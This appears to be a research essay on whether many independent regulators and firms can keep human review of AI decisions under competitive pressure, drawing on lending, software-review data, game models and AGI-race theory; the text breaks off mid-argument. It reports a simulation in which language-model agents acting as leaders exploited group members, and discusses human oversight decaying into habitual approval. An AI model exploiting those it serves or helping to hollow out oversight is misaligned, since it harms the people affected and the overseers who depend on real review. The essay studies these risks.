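# Whether Polycentric Governance Can Withstand Competitive Pressure to Delegate to AI

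## Polycentric governance, delegation to AI and the question between them

In polycentric governance, many formally independent centres of decision adjust to one another under a general system of rules. American political scientists developed the idea from 1961 onwards to explain how metropolitan areas with many overlapping public bodies function. Scholars now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), which legislatures, regulators, courts, standards bodies and the developers themselves all govern in part. Firms are handing decisions that employees used to make to AI systems, and a firm that drops human review may operate faster and more cheaply than one that keeps it. Governments also compete for investment and military advantage. It is an open question whether these separate authorities can preserve people's ability to check and reverse AI systems' decisions, or whether competition will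 weaken them all.

Consumer lending in Egypt is one example. In October 2026 the fintech Klivvr expected to soon let AI agents decide on loans without human approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt’s lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026). A rival that keeps its credit officers has a cost problem, because reviewing every small loan by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on it. Synapse Analytics, which sells lending software to more than 50 institutions, claims that its clients approve up to five times more customers with 40% fewer bad loans than before. These are a vendor's claims about its own product and should be treated with caution, but the rival's board could feel that it must follow even if it believed only some of them.

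In principle, many bodies could object. Klivvr's own board could require a human signature, as could the Financial Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for Egypt's consumer finance companies, or the central bank where the lender is a bank. Parliament could legislate, and a court could hear a rejected borrower's claim. Auditors, insurers and the investors who fund the loans could make human review a condition of doing business. Synapse could build human review into the product, and I-Score, the country's only licensed private credit bureau, could press for it. Even the rival counts as a governance centre, since it sets rules for its own use of AI and can decline to copy Klivvr.

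That makes about ten checks on paper, and some of them depend on each other. From April 2027, consumer finance companies must consult a rating from I-Score, the credit bureau, before they approve credit. But I-Score also runs a platform for automated credit decisions that uses Synapse's engine, and EnterpriseAM reads the new rule as making such decisions easier to adopt. So the regulator, the bureau and the supplier could all slow the shift to automated decisions, but for now they are helping it. They may be right to do so, because fewer than half of Egyptian adults have a bank or mobile-money account, and a model that uses phone and utility payments can help lenders reach people with no credit history. Other executives in the industry still want a human in the loop.

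### What makes governance polycentric

The word goes back to *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who modeled the idea on science. In *Polycentricity*, Aligica and Tarko (2012) recount his argument that science succeeds because researchers choose their own problems and methods and adjust to what others find, while a common ideal of truth keeps their work coherent. He thought no authority could direct them to the truth, because nobody knows in advance what it is. He saw the same pattern in markets and courts.

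Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, applied the idea to government. Reformers wanted to merge overlapping counties, special districts and agencies. Ostrom and his colleagues answered that different public services may work best at different scales, so overlap need not be a fault. In a passage that McGinnis (2015) reproduces in *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, they described a polycentric system as having "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". More important for AI, they added that whether the centres really act independently "is an empirical question in particular cases". The formal structure cannot settle it, because a regulator with its own statute may still copy its neighbour or do what the largest firm in the sector asks. A footnote in the 1961 paper also concedes that competition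 among governments can do harm and may then need some central decision-making.

Eleven years later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that the first paper had seriously neglected rules. He defined a polycentric order as one where many elements act independently while adjusting to one another "within a general system of rules". No single office in such a system has a monopoly on legitimate force. Ostrom read Polanyi as doubting that government itself could work this way and assuming that some small group would always need final authority. He replied that Hamilton and Madison had already designed a government without such a group, by giving each branch enough independence and veto power to hold the others to the constitution.

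He set three conditions for polycentric systems to perform well: the governing units match the scale of the problems they handle, they can cooperate when all of them would gain, and some other arrangement exists to resolve their conflicts. AI lending already makes the first condition harder to meet, because a supplier can sell one model to lenders in many countries while each supervisor oversees only its own country.

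Aligica and Tarko turned these descriptions into something closer to a checklist. Centres must put different ideas into practice, not just propose them. They must run their own operations without orders from the level above. The people who live under the rules must also find them useful; if they do not, Aligica and Tarko hold that the system is not polycentric, however many centres it has. A rule on human review may have trouble meeting this last requirement, because a lender who loses business by obeying the rule will not find it useful for long unless it also binds rivals. Aligica and Tarko also list ways in which a polycentric system can break down, which they count as nine although the list has ten entries. For instance, centres may stop trying different things or lack the information they need to decide.

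Fragmentation is a weaker notion than polycentricity. It means only that a patchwork of bodies with different scopes, members and rules deals with one issue. If those bodies ignore one another or recognise no common rules, the patchwork is not polycentric. Decentralisation means that a central authority hands powers down to lower bodies, and it can usually take them back. In international relations, a regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international arrangements on one issue with no hierarchy among them. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes the global governance of AI in those terms.

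Some recent writing on AI uses "polycentric" more loosely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines polycentric governance as governance that emerges from many independent participants without a central authority, for example when they voluntarily adopt common identity or certification tools. It calls a common framework that binds every participant "federated governance". Two people can therefore disagree about whether polycentric governance of AI works because they define it differently. If general rules are missing, a follower of Ostrom will conclude that the system is not yet polycentric, while someone using the looser definition will see a defect in polycentric governance itself. However, Ostrom's definition allows a defender to dismiss every failure as not truly polycentric. To prevent this, evaluators can check whether general rules exist before looking at how well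 the system performed.

### Delegation by degrees

Delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system, with varying amounts of human review. At the lowest level, the system only advises. For example, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes how banks now let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. At the next level, the system proposes decisions and an officer approves each one. Above that, the system decides and acts while people watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. At the highest level, which Klivvr is moving toward, nobody reviews the decisions.

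The degree of delegation on paper can differ from the degree in practice. Ahmed Abaza, who runs Synapse, says that banks which once approved around 10,000 people a month may end up approving 10,000 a day. If we assume, to get a sense of scale, that an officer needs 20 minutes to read a file properly, a bank needs about 20 officers for 10,000 files a month and more than 400 for 10,000 a day. If it keeps the original 20 and still has them sign everything, each file gets just under a minute. An officer still approves every loan, but has too little time to check it properly.

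Human oversight has to mean that people can, in practice, monitor, question, stop or reverse what an AI system does. Speed makes this harder even where nobody intends to remove human oversight. Deutsche Bank has used AI to cut some decisions on smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes, according to CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. The bank has also built an internal platform to monitor and control its AI agents. It will need one, because a process that takes minutes leaves people little time to read what they are meant to check.

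The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive takes another route to oversight. According to the European Parliament's summary, it gives borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. Under this right, Mondaq reports, borrowers can obtain a clear explanation, state their own view, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. No person has to look at a loan until a borrower asks. This protects the ability to question and reverse a decision, but it does much less for monitoring. If few women appear among a lender's past borrowers, a model may learn to turn women away. Each applicant sees only her own refusal, so somebody has to look across thousands of files to find the pattern.

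Delegation also creates a structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors and requires no accident or ill intent. Each lender may have a sound reason to cut back on reviews and may break no law, yet together the lenders can leave borrowers with nobody to appeal to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar gradual loss of control, with no single agent or defining event, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the reasoning to whole societies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant imagined people delegating more and more of their decisions to the same tools from the two largest AI companies.

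### Who governs AI use, and under whose rules

AI governance has many centres. In the United States they include Congress, federal agencies, the courts, governors, attorneys general and 50 state legislatures. The state legislatures had 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The EU has its own institutions, national supervisors and courts, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board. In China authority is more centralised, but local governments have played a pivotal part in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it, according to Wu (2025). International organisations and standards bodies work across borders. Auditors, insurers and independent evaluators can monitor what firms do or price the risks, and AI developers and the firms that use AI write rules for themselves.

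Many centres plainly exist, then. Whether they share general rules depends on where one looks.

EU regulation of lending comes close to Ostrom's picture of autonomous centres under one set of rules, with courts to settle conflicts. A directive binds each member state to a result but lets it choose the means (Library of Congress, 2023, *European Union*). The credit directive works this way, and member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The AI Act also bears on these loans, since the proposal for it classed systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Global Relay). Decker, in *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union*, regards the AI Board as a polycentric system embedded in the wider EU structure.

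Governing centres in the United States, Ostrom's prime example of polycentric governance, share a constitution and a court system, but they disagree about which of them has authority over the others on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the federal actions, neither of which is a statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. This sequence does not prove that the suits caused the change, but it is the kind of evidence that would help show how independent a formally independent centre is.

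Americans also disagree about what the general rules should be. The National Governors Association wants Washington to handle national and international risks and the states to keep the areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) covers a debate in which a Utah legislator defended the states as "laboratories of democracy", while the head of a technology trade group asked for one consistent national standard. Within Congress, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

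Common rules are thinnest between countries. The United Nations University (UNU) describes international frameworks, national rules and industry standards as separate layers that often develop on their own. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more hopeful and sees a distributed architecture in which forums align on common problems without uniform regulation. Whether international governance counts as polycentric depends largely on how strictly one reads "rules". McGinnis would accept shared norms and understandings in place of an overarching legal system, and on that reading parts of international governance might qualify. On Ostrom's stricter reading, the EU is polycentric, the United States is polycentric with its general rules in dispute, and the world as a whole is probably still a regime complex.

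### The dispute in six premises

Those who expect polycentric governance to be resilient rely on three claims:

1. The centres are independent of one another.
2. One centre can catch what another misses.
3. What succeeds in one place spreads to others.

Those who expect it to give way rely on these:

4. The centres, or the firms they govern, compete.
5. Human oversight costs speed.
6. The same competitive pressure reaches every centre.

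A good deal of theory supports optimism about polycentric governance. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) holds that when authorities have overlapping jurisdictions, their redundancy makes the system resilient and their diversity helps it adapt. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that parallel experiments speed up the search for rules that work locally, and that dispersed veto points make the system harder to capture. McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, credits institutions built from below with more legitimacy and a better fit to local conditions. There is also field evidence, though it comes from American policing. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that mixed systems of small and large police departments generally outperformed consolidated ones.

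On the other side, *AI regulation* supports premise 4 (competition). It analyses governance as a game in which firms can share their gains with jurisdictions that keep regulation low and governments fear falling behind one another. War is the starkest setting for premise 5 (oversight reduces speed). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders who compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper AI systems will choose the AI. Arms control experts accept that human control reduces efficiency but respond that adequate control is worth the loss.

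Competition among centres can also be a *discipline*, and a recent model shows how far that goes. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, study members who hand decisions to a leader, which they call delegation whether or not the leader is an AI. In the simplest version a group of $m$ members, leader included, splits a fixed cost $\kappa$, so each pays $\kappa/m$. If one member leaves, the leader's own share rises by $\kappa/(m(m-1))$, an amount that shrinks quickly as the group grows. Exploiting one member brings the leader a gain $d$ per round. The member cannot leave for $L$ rounds, and then notices and leaves with probability $\alpha$. After each round the game continues with probability $\delta$. The leader has no reason to exploit a member as long as

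$$\alpha\,\delta^{L}\,\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)} \;\ge\; d\,(1-\delta^{L}).$$

If $\kappa=100$, $d=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\delta=0.9$ (numbers chosen for illustration), the threat of exit protects members in groups of up to 21 when lock-in lasts one round. When it lasts five rounds, the limit falls to 9, so 30 people who all want to belong to an accountable group need at least four leaders. If members never notice what the leader does, $\alpha$ is zero and exit protects nobody. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations with 30 AI agents each, several centres kept emerging but did not last. Groups grew, leaders exploited members, members left and new groups formed. The larger of two language models, GPT-6 Sol, started exploiting members more often than the smaller, GPT-6 Luna, in the same situations.

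The model leaves out competition between firms on speed, as well as auditors, courts and reputation, which can raise the limit according to the paper. It does specify what customers can achieve by leaving. A borrower who never learns that no person read their file is like a member with $\alpha$ near zero, and losing one client will barely affect a supplier with thousands.

Polycentric governance could hold even if premises 4 and 5 are both true, provided that some centre with the power to stop a firm is free of the pressure. The conflict is therefore between premise 1 (the centres are independent) and premise 6 (the pressure reaches all of them). Chatham House reports a shift from safety to competitiveness in places that have little else in common. Britain has turned to securing American investment, middle powers worry about losing access to frontier technology, and many developing countries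 put access to AI infrastructure first. Wu finds that industry imposes market discipline on regulators in both the United States and China, at the central and the local level. Dependence can also be technical. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people with access to enough computing power can do the research that would hold AI developers to account.

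None of this shows that every centre has given in to competitive pressure. A judge, for example, does not lose market share by ruling against a lender. But the number of centres is a poor guide to the number of independent ones. Premise 3 (success spreads) can also support either side, because if lenders measure success by loans approved per day, the practice that spreads will be removing review.

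### What "withstand" would mean

Whether a polycentric system can withstand competitive pressure is tested only when someone drops human review and gains by it. Suppose a lender does. The system withstands the pressure if, some years later, people can still stop and reverse the decisions that matter most to those affected, partly because one or more of its centres acted.

Most of this is observable. Minutes per file are easy to record, and so are the share of AI proposals that reviewers overturn and the share of complaints that change a decision. A reviewer who overturns nothing may have an excellent model or no time to read, and planting a few files with known errors would show which. The timing of objections is just as informative. If rivals need six months to copy a lender that has dropped review, and the first effective objection comes after two years, the rivals will already have dropped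 review too. An objection should count as effective only if it changes conduct, for example because the lender puts reviewers back or loses its licence or funding, so a critical letter would not be enough. One would also check whether the lenders that kept their reviewers could afford to go on doing so.

The clearest failure would be a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower a standard in response to one another until all are below the level they would have chosen together. Nobody can observe that level directly, but the commitments firms and regulators made before the competitive pressure began are a usable estimate. They tend to overstate it, since commitments are easy to make at that stage.

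More delegation to AI does not in itself mean that governance has failed. A bank whose officers stop approving every loan and instead study a well-drawn sample may catch more errors than before. If the officers can still halt the system and reverse its decisions, oversight has changed form without shrinking. The survival of many centres does not show success either, because ten regulators could remain after humans have stopped reviewing decisions. A single authority might have done better or worse under the same pressure, so the comparison should include one. For Klivvr, the question is how many other lenders had followed by the time anyone with the power to object did so.

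## How competition removes human oversight inside firms

A firm can lose human oversight without deciding to abolish it. If its AI systems start to produce more work than its reviewers can read, managers must either slow the systems down or let some of the work through unread. Competition can push managers to let it through, because a rival may already be doing so.

In this example with invented numbers, two lenders sell the same small loan, and each earns 3 per loan after paying 4 for a person to review the file. Neither has much reason to cut its price, since its reviewers limit how many loans it can handle. Then one lender buys an AI system that assesses files far faster than people can read them, and review becomes the bottleneck. The lender drops human review, saves 4 per loan and cuts its price by 3, so it now earns 4. The other lender has to match the price to keep its customers, and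 it earns nothing. If it drops review as well, both lenders can take on every borrower who applies, and they compete harder than before. If the price ends up 5.5 lower than at the start, each lender earns 1.5 per loan, half of what it earned when both reviewed.

Borrowers gain from the lower price, so the fall in profits is not in itself a loss to society. Any loss would come from errors that a reviewer would have caught. Deadlines can also push banks to drop human review, because a business that can get an answer from one bank in minutes may not wait weeks for another.

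### Two lenders and one choice

The example does not yet include the cost of errors. Let $L$ be the loss that a lender itself expects to bear from unpaid loans, refunds, fines and departing customers if it drops review. One lender's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep review** | 3 | 0 |
| **Drop review** | 4 − L | 1.5 − L |

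If its rival keeps review, a firm does better by dropping it when $4 - L > 3$, which means $L$ is below 1. If the rival has already dropped review, the firm does better by dropping it too when $1.5 - L > 0$, which means $L$ is below 1.5.

If $L$ is below 1, each lender drops review whatever the other does. Both end up with $1.5 - L$ when they could have had 3, which is a race to the bottom in the strict sense. If $L$ is above 1.5, each keeps review whatever the other does, and competition doesn't harm oversight. If $L$ is between 1 and 1.5, each lender does best by copying the other, so the market can settle with both keeping review or both dropping it.

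Expectations decide which of the two it will be. If a lender puts the probability that its rival will drop review at $p$, dropping pays when

$$p > 2(L-1).$$

At $L = 1.2$, a lender that sees a 40% chance of its competitor automating has enough reason to automate too. A vendor could therefore get a lender to automate when it would rather not by persuading it that its competitor is about to. A believable promise from the competitor not to automate could prevent this.

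The thresholds will probably rise over time. A lender gains 1 by dropping review first and saves 1.5 by dropping it once its rivals have. Both amounts should grow as AI makes the rest of the process cheaper and human review becomes a larger share of the cost. A fine that protects oversight this year may be too small in two years.

$L$ does not include harm to outsiders. Suppose dropping review causes errors that cost 5 in total, and the lender bears 15% of that while wrongly refused borrowers bear the rest. Then $L$ is 0.75 and both lenders drop review, although the errors cost more than the 4 that each lender saves. If the law made a lender bear more than 20% of the cost, keeping review could be stable for both, and above 30% neither would ever gain by dropping it. Liability can restore oversight without anyone ordering it, as long as somebody can detect the harm and trace it to the lender.

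The game has only two players, and each chooses once whether to keep or drop review. Real firms can reduce review gradually, which is harder for a rival or a regulator to see.

### A software company that doubled its output

Software offers the best measurements of this decline in oversight, because every code change leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reads before the author merges it into the main program.

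The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, because developers chose when to start using AI and the early adopters were already unusually productive. The researchers had enough data for 564 people, of whom 113 never adopted AI.

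Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use raised output by 46% at April 2026 usage levels, with the rest of the increase due to a company-wide trend. Two alternative methods suited to staggered adoption gave smaller effects, neither significant at the 5% level. It is fairly certain that AI raised output, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

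Meanwhile, the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 39 of the 100 and roughly 65 of the 310. Careful reading therefore increased by about two thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People seem to have had a fairly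 fixed amount of attention to give, and the company handled most of the extra pull requests without a careful human reading.

He and colleagues compared the company's pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The volume of work that AI created appears to have reduced human review of all pull requests, not just those labelled as AI-written.

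Quality held up on the available measures. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse, though these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. In the terms of the game, the company saw no $L$. $L$ may have been small, or it may appear in three years, but a manager looking at those charts in April 2026 would have made the same decision either way.

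The study supports the early steps of the mechanism: output outgrew review, review became the bottleneck, and the company routed work around it. It has no data on the later steps. The pressure came from the company's own target, and the researchers did not observe a careful competitor losing customers. Other firms also push their staff to use AI. Shopify, for example, has made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of its staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. These policies could reflect either competitive pressure or a management fashion. The company in the study was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with no limits on AI spending and many new code repositories, so the researchers regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

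The researchers checked whether developers had gamed the target and found little sign of it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers had no measure of what the added code was worth to customers, and spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. If much of the extra output has little value, a firm that keeps its reviewers falls only slightly behind its competitors, and the payoff of 0 in the game is too low.

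This is a good objection, but it helps the careful firm only if managers know what the output is worth. The company counted merged pull requests, which captured the gain in speed but none of the loss in review. A board that compared itself with a rival on that count would feel the pressure even if customers had noticed no difference.

Evidence from public code repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Pull requests without traces of AI received human review about 80% of the time throughout the period. The rate for those with traces was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when contributors are weighted, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents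 at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. So the heaviest users of agents were people already more inclined to skip review, and they skipped it more often after they began using agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests combining human and AI work closed without any explicit review. It also reports that contributors with little ownership of the code got their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although a project would normally want the opposite.

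### Approval by habit

When a person still approves everything, planted errors can show how much oversight is left. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paid for such a test on Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code and asks the user's permission for individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of these requests, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

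Using both the testers and the automated check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six commands that the check had let through. A person who has clicked "approve" fifty times that day adds little protection.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It also reports that business customers who use the automated mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though busier teams may be more likely to switch to it. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automated mode. However, users had chosen the mode themselves, and an AI model did the grading. The finding that people approve by habit seems solid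 even to someone sceptical of the vendor, since it needs only the logs, but the claim that automated checking is safer in general needs an independent test.

From 14 August 2026, the automated mode was the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Customers can switch it off, but a single supplier still changed how much many firms delegate by default, and most of them never had to discuss it. Users were already moving toward more delegation. The Decoder reported on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and gave it more freedom as they gained experience.

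This reduces human oversight only slightly, because people who approve nearly every command were hardly overseeing the system to begin with. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them. People apparently exercise judgement when asked what the system should do, but stop by the time they are asked to approve a fortieth command. A firm that had its staff review plans instead of commands could delegate more and oversee better.

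But competition gives a firm no particular reason to make that trade well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals held steady at about half of all pull requests, while the share with written comments nearly halved. The company kept the approvals, which take little effort, but reviewers did much less of the reading.

### Errors that return to the firm and errors that do not

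Liability, customers and costly mistakes raise $L$, and for many kinds of error they may raise it enough for firms to keep human oversight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because a safer product is often a better one. Similarly, RAND argues that firms and countries that manage AI risk well may gain an advantage where damaging incidents are common.

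Both arguments work best for errors that are frequent, visible and expensive to the firm that makes them. For rare catastrophes, by contrast, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that leading developers neglect the necessary research, and it cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Firms have less incentive to prevent rare disasters because the losses do not show up in this year's accounts and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

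The distinction leads to a testable prediction about lending. Competition should leave lenders with good checks against borrowers who will not repay, because lenders lose their own money on bad loans. Checks that protect rejected applicants should disappear first, because a lender that wrongly refuses a creditworthy person misses a small profit without noticing, while that person may lose a business.

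Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms deploy AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' mistakes, in which case deployment may come too late for society's good. A lender that can copy its rival within a few months, and lose few customers in the meantime, has a decent reason to let the rival go first.

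### Racing toward an outcome no firm wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why firms may not be most careful where the danger is greatest. The two-lender game suggests that they would be, because a large enough $L$ protects oversight and the largest possible $L$ is a catastrophe that destroys the firm along with everyone else.

In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. The model covers developers, not lenders, but one way a developer can gain speed is to cut the hours its staff spend checking AI systems.

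As more firms enter the race to AGI, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. Past a critical number of firms, they still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

A simplified example, using numbers that are not from the paper, shows why. Suppose there are two firms, the first to build AGI gains 100, and each firm loses 1,000 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. If AGI has a 20% chance of causing doom, the winner expects $100 - 200 = -100$. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give them 0. But a firm that races has an even chance of winning and expects $50 - 200 = -150$, while a firm that withdraws and lets its rival build AGI expects $-200$, so each firm keeps racing. Dziuda said in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of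 the three researchers work, that firms race "because other firms are racing".

The catastrophe does not deter racing because staying out of the race does not avoid it. The same reasoning applies to the lending game, where $L$ counts only the losses a lender can avoid by keeping its reviewers. If unreviewed lending across the market caused a financial crisis, a lender that had kept its reviewers would suffer too, so fear of a crisis gives it little reason to keep them.

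A less intuitive result is that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer but can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on the number of firms. When there are few firms and AGI is still worth having on balance, extra resources can lower the risk because developers can spend on safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A government that restricts computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical number.

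Every new developer is also a new governance centre, but in this model it makes all the others less careful, so polycentric governance can't be judged by the number of centres alone. The kind of entrant also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances, and the Harris School's account adds that such a project could encourage private developers to be more careful.

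Other models give different results on how far danger deters racing. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, studies a race between states and finds that a catastrophe which strikes everyone cancels out of each player's calculation, however large it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, who find that low risk sustains perpetual racing between two firms but high risk rules it out. A firm's choice depends largely on whether it thinks its own restraint reduces the danger. In the example above, withdrawing becomes the better choice if it cuts the chance of doom from 20% to below 15%. A firm with one rival might believe it could achieve this, but a firm with nineteen probably would not.

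Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities as tied for the most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. With pragmatic mitigations, their average estimate was no higher than 10%, though it stayed above 10% for five other risks. These figures are the experts' beliefs, and there is no track record for judging their accuracy.

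### When institutions no longer need people

The firms discussed so far still depend on people as workers and customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and his colleagues ask what happens if that dependence ends. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century.

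One argument is that if AI replaces human labour, workers lose influence over firms and citizens lose influence over the state. A strike is little threat to a firm with few workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that give it up. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder to bring human reviewers back. Companies that profit from these changes can then spend the money on shaping policy.

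Institutions served people partly because they needed them. But slave economies depended completely on the people they abused, so labour gave people leverage only where they were free to withhold it. People can also be served without being needed. Retired people draw pensions although no employer needs them, largely because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. States that live on oil revenue are perhaps the nearest comparison to a society that no longer needs its people's labour, and they range from Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, to dictatorships. This suggests that deliberate control can survive without economic need if it is strong beforehand. But no society has yet tried this with almost everyone's labour replaced, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that this makes the importance of institutions' dependence on people hard to recognise.

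The argument also assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Software is well ahead of other fields. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, whereas its earlier study, according to The Decoder, found agents barely present outside software development. The game also shows that careful firms fall behind only where $L$ is small, and nobody has yet measured $L$ across an industry.

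Consumer choice is supposed to be one way people keep control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe risks, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs got more approval than average. Users rate conversations on the spot and might judge them differently on reflection, and some later regretted sending messages the AI had written for them. A company that follows its ratings would still have no reason to correct the problem.

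The argument also holds for a single firm, without a forecast about the whole economy. A lender's 400 loan officers can each refuse to sign, complain to a regulator or talk to a journalist. They can protect the public partly because the lender needs them to do its work. If the lender replaces them with an automated check, its error rate may well fall, but borrowers and regulators lose the insiders most likely to tell them when something is wrong.

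## When AI companies hold back on condition that rivals do

A lender that wants to keep its loan officers can offer to do so for as long as its rivals keep theirs. This is conditional restraint, which means keeping a costly safeguard on condition that rivals keep it too. In 2026 the leading AI developers put such conditions in writing, paused some of their own work, and promised to let outsiders check what they do.

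A company's offer to hold back if its rivals do is believable only where each firm does best by copying its rival, as in the middle range of the two-lender game. Below that range, a lender gains by breaking its promise when its rival keeps its own, and above it, neither lender needs a promise.

Repeated competition can make the offer believable even when $L$, a lender's own loss from dropping review, is small. Suppose each lender keeps review until it finds out that the other has dropped it, and then drops it for good. A cheat earns $4-L$ per round for the $k$ rounds before its rival finds out and $1.5-L$ afterwards, whereas an honest lender earns 3 throughout. If a lender counts each round as worth a fraction $\delta$ of the round before, cheating does not pay as long as

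$$\delta^{k} \;\ge\; \frac{1-L}{2.5}.$$

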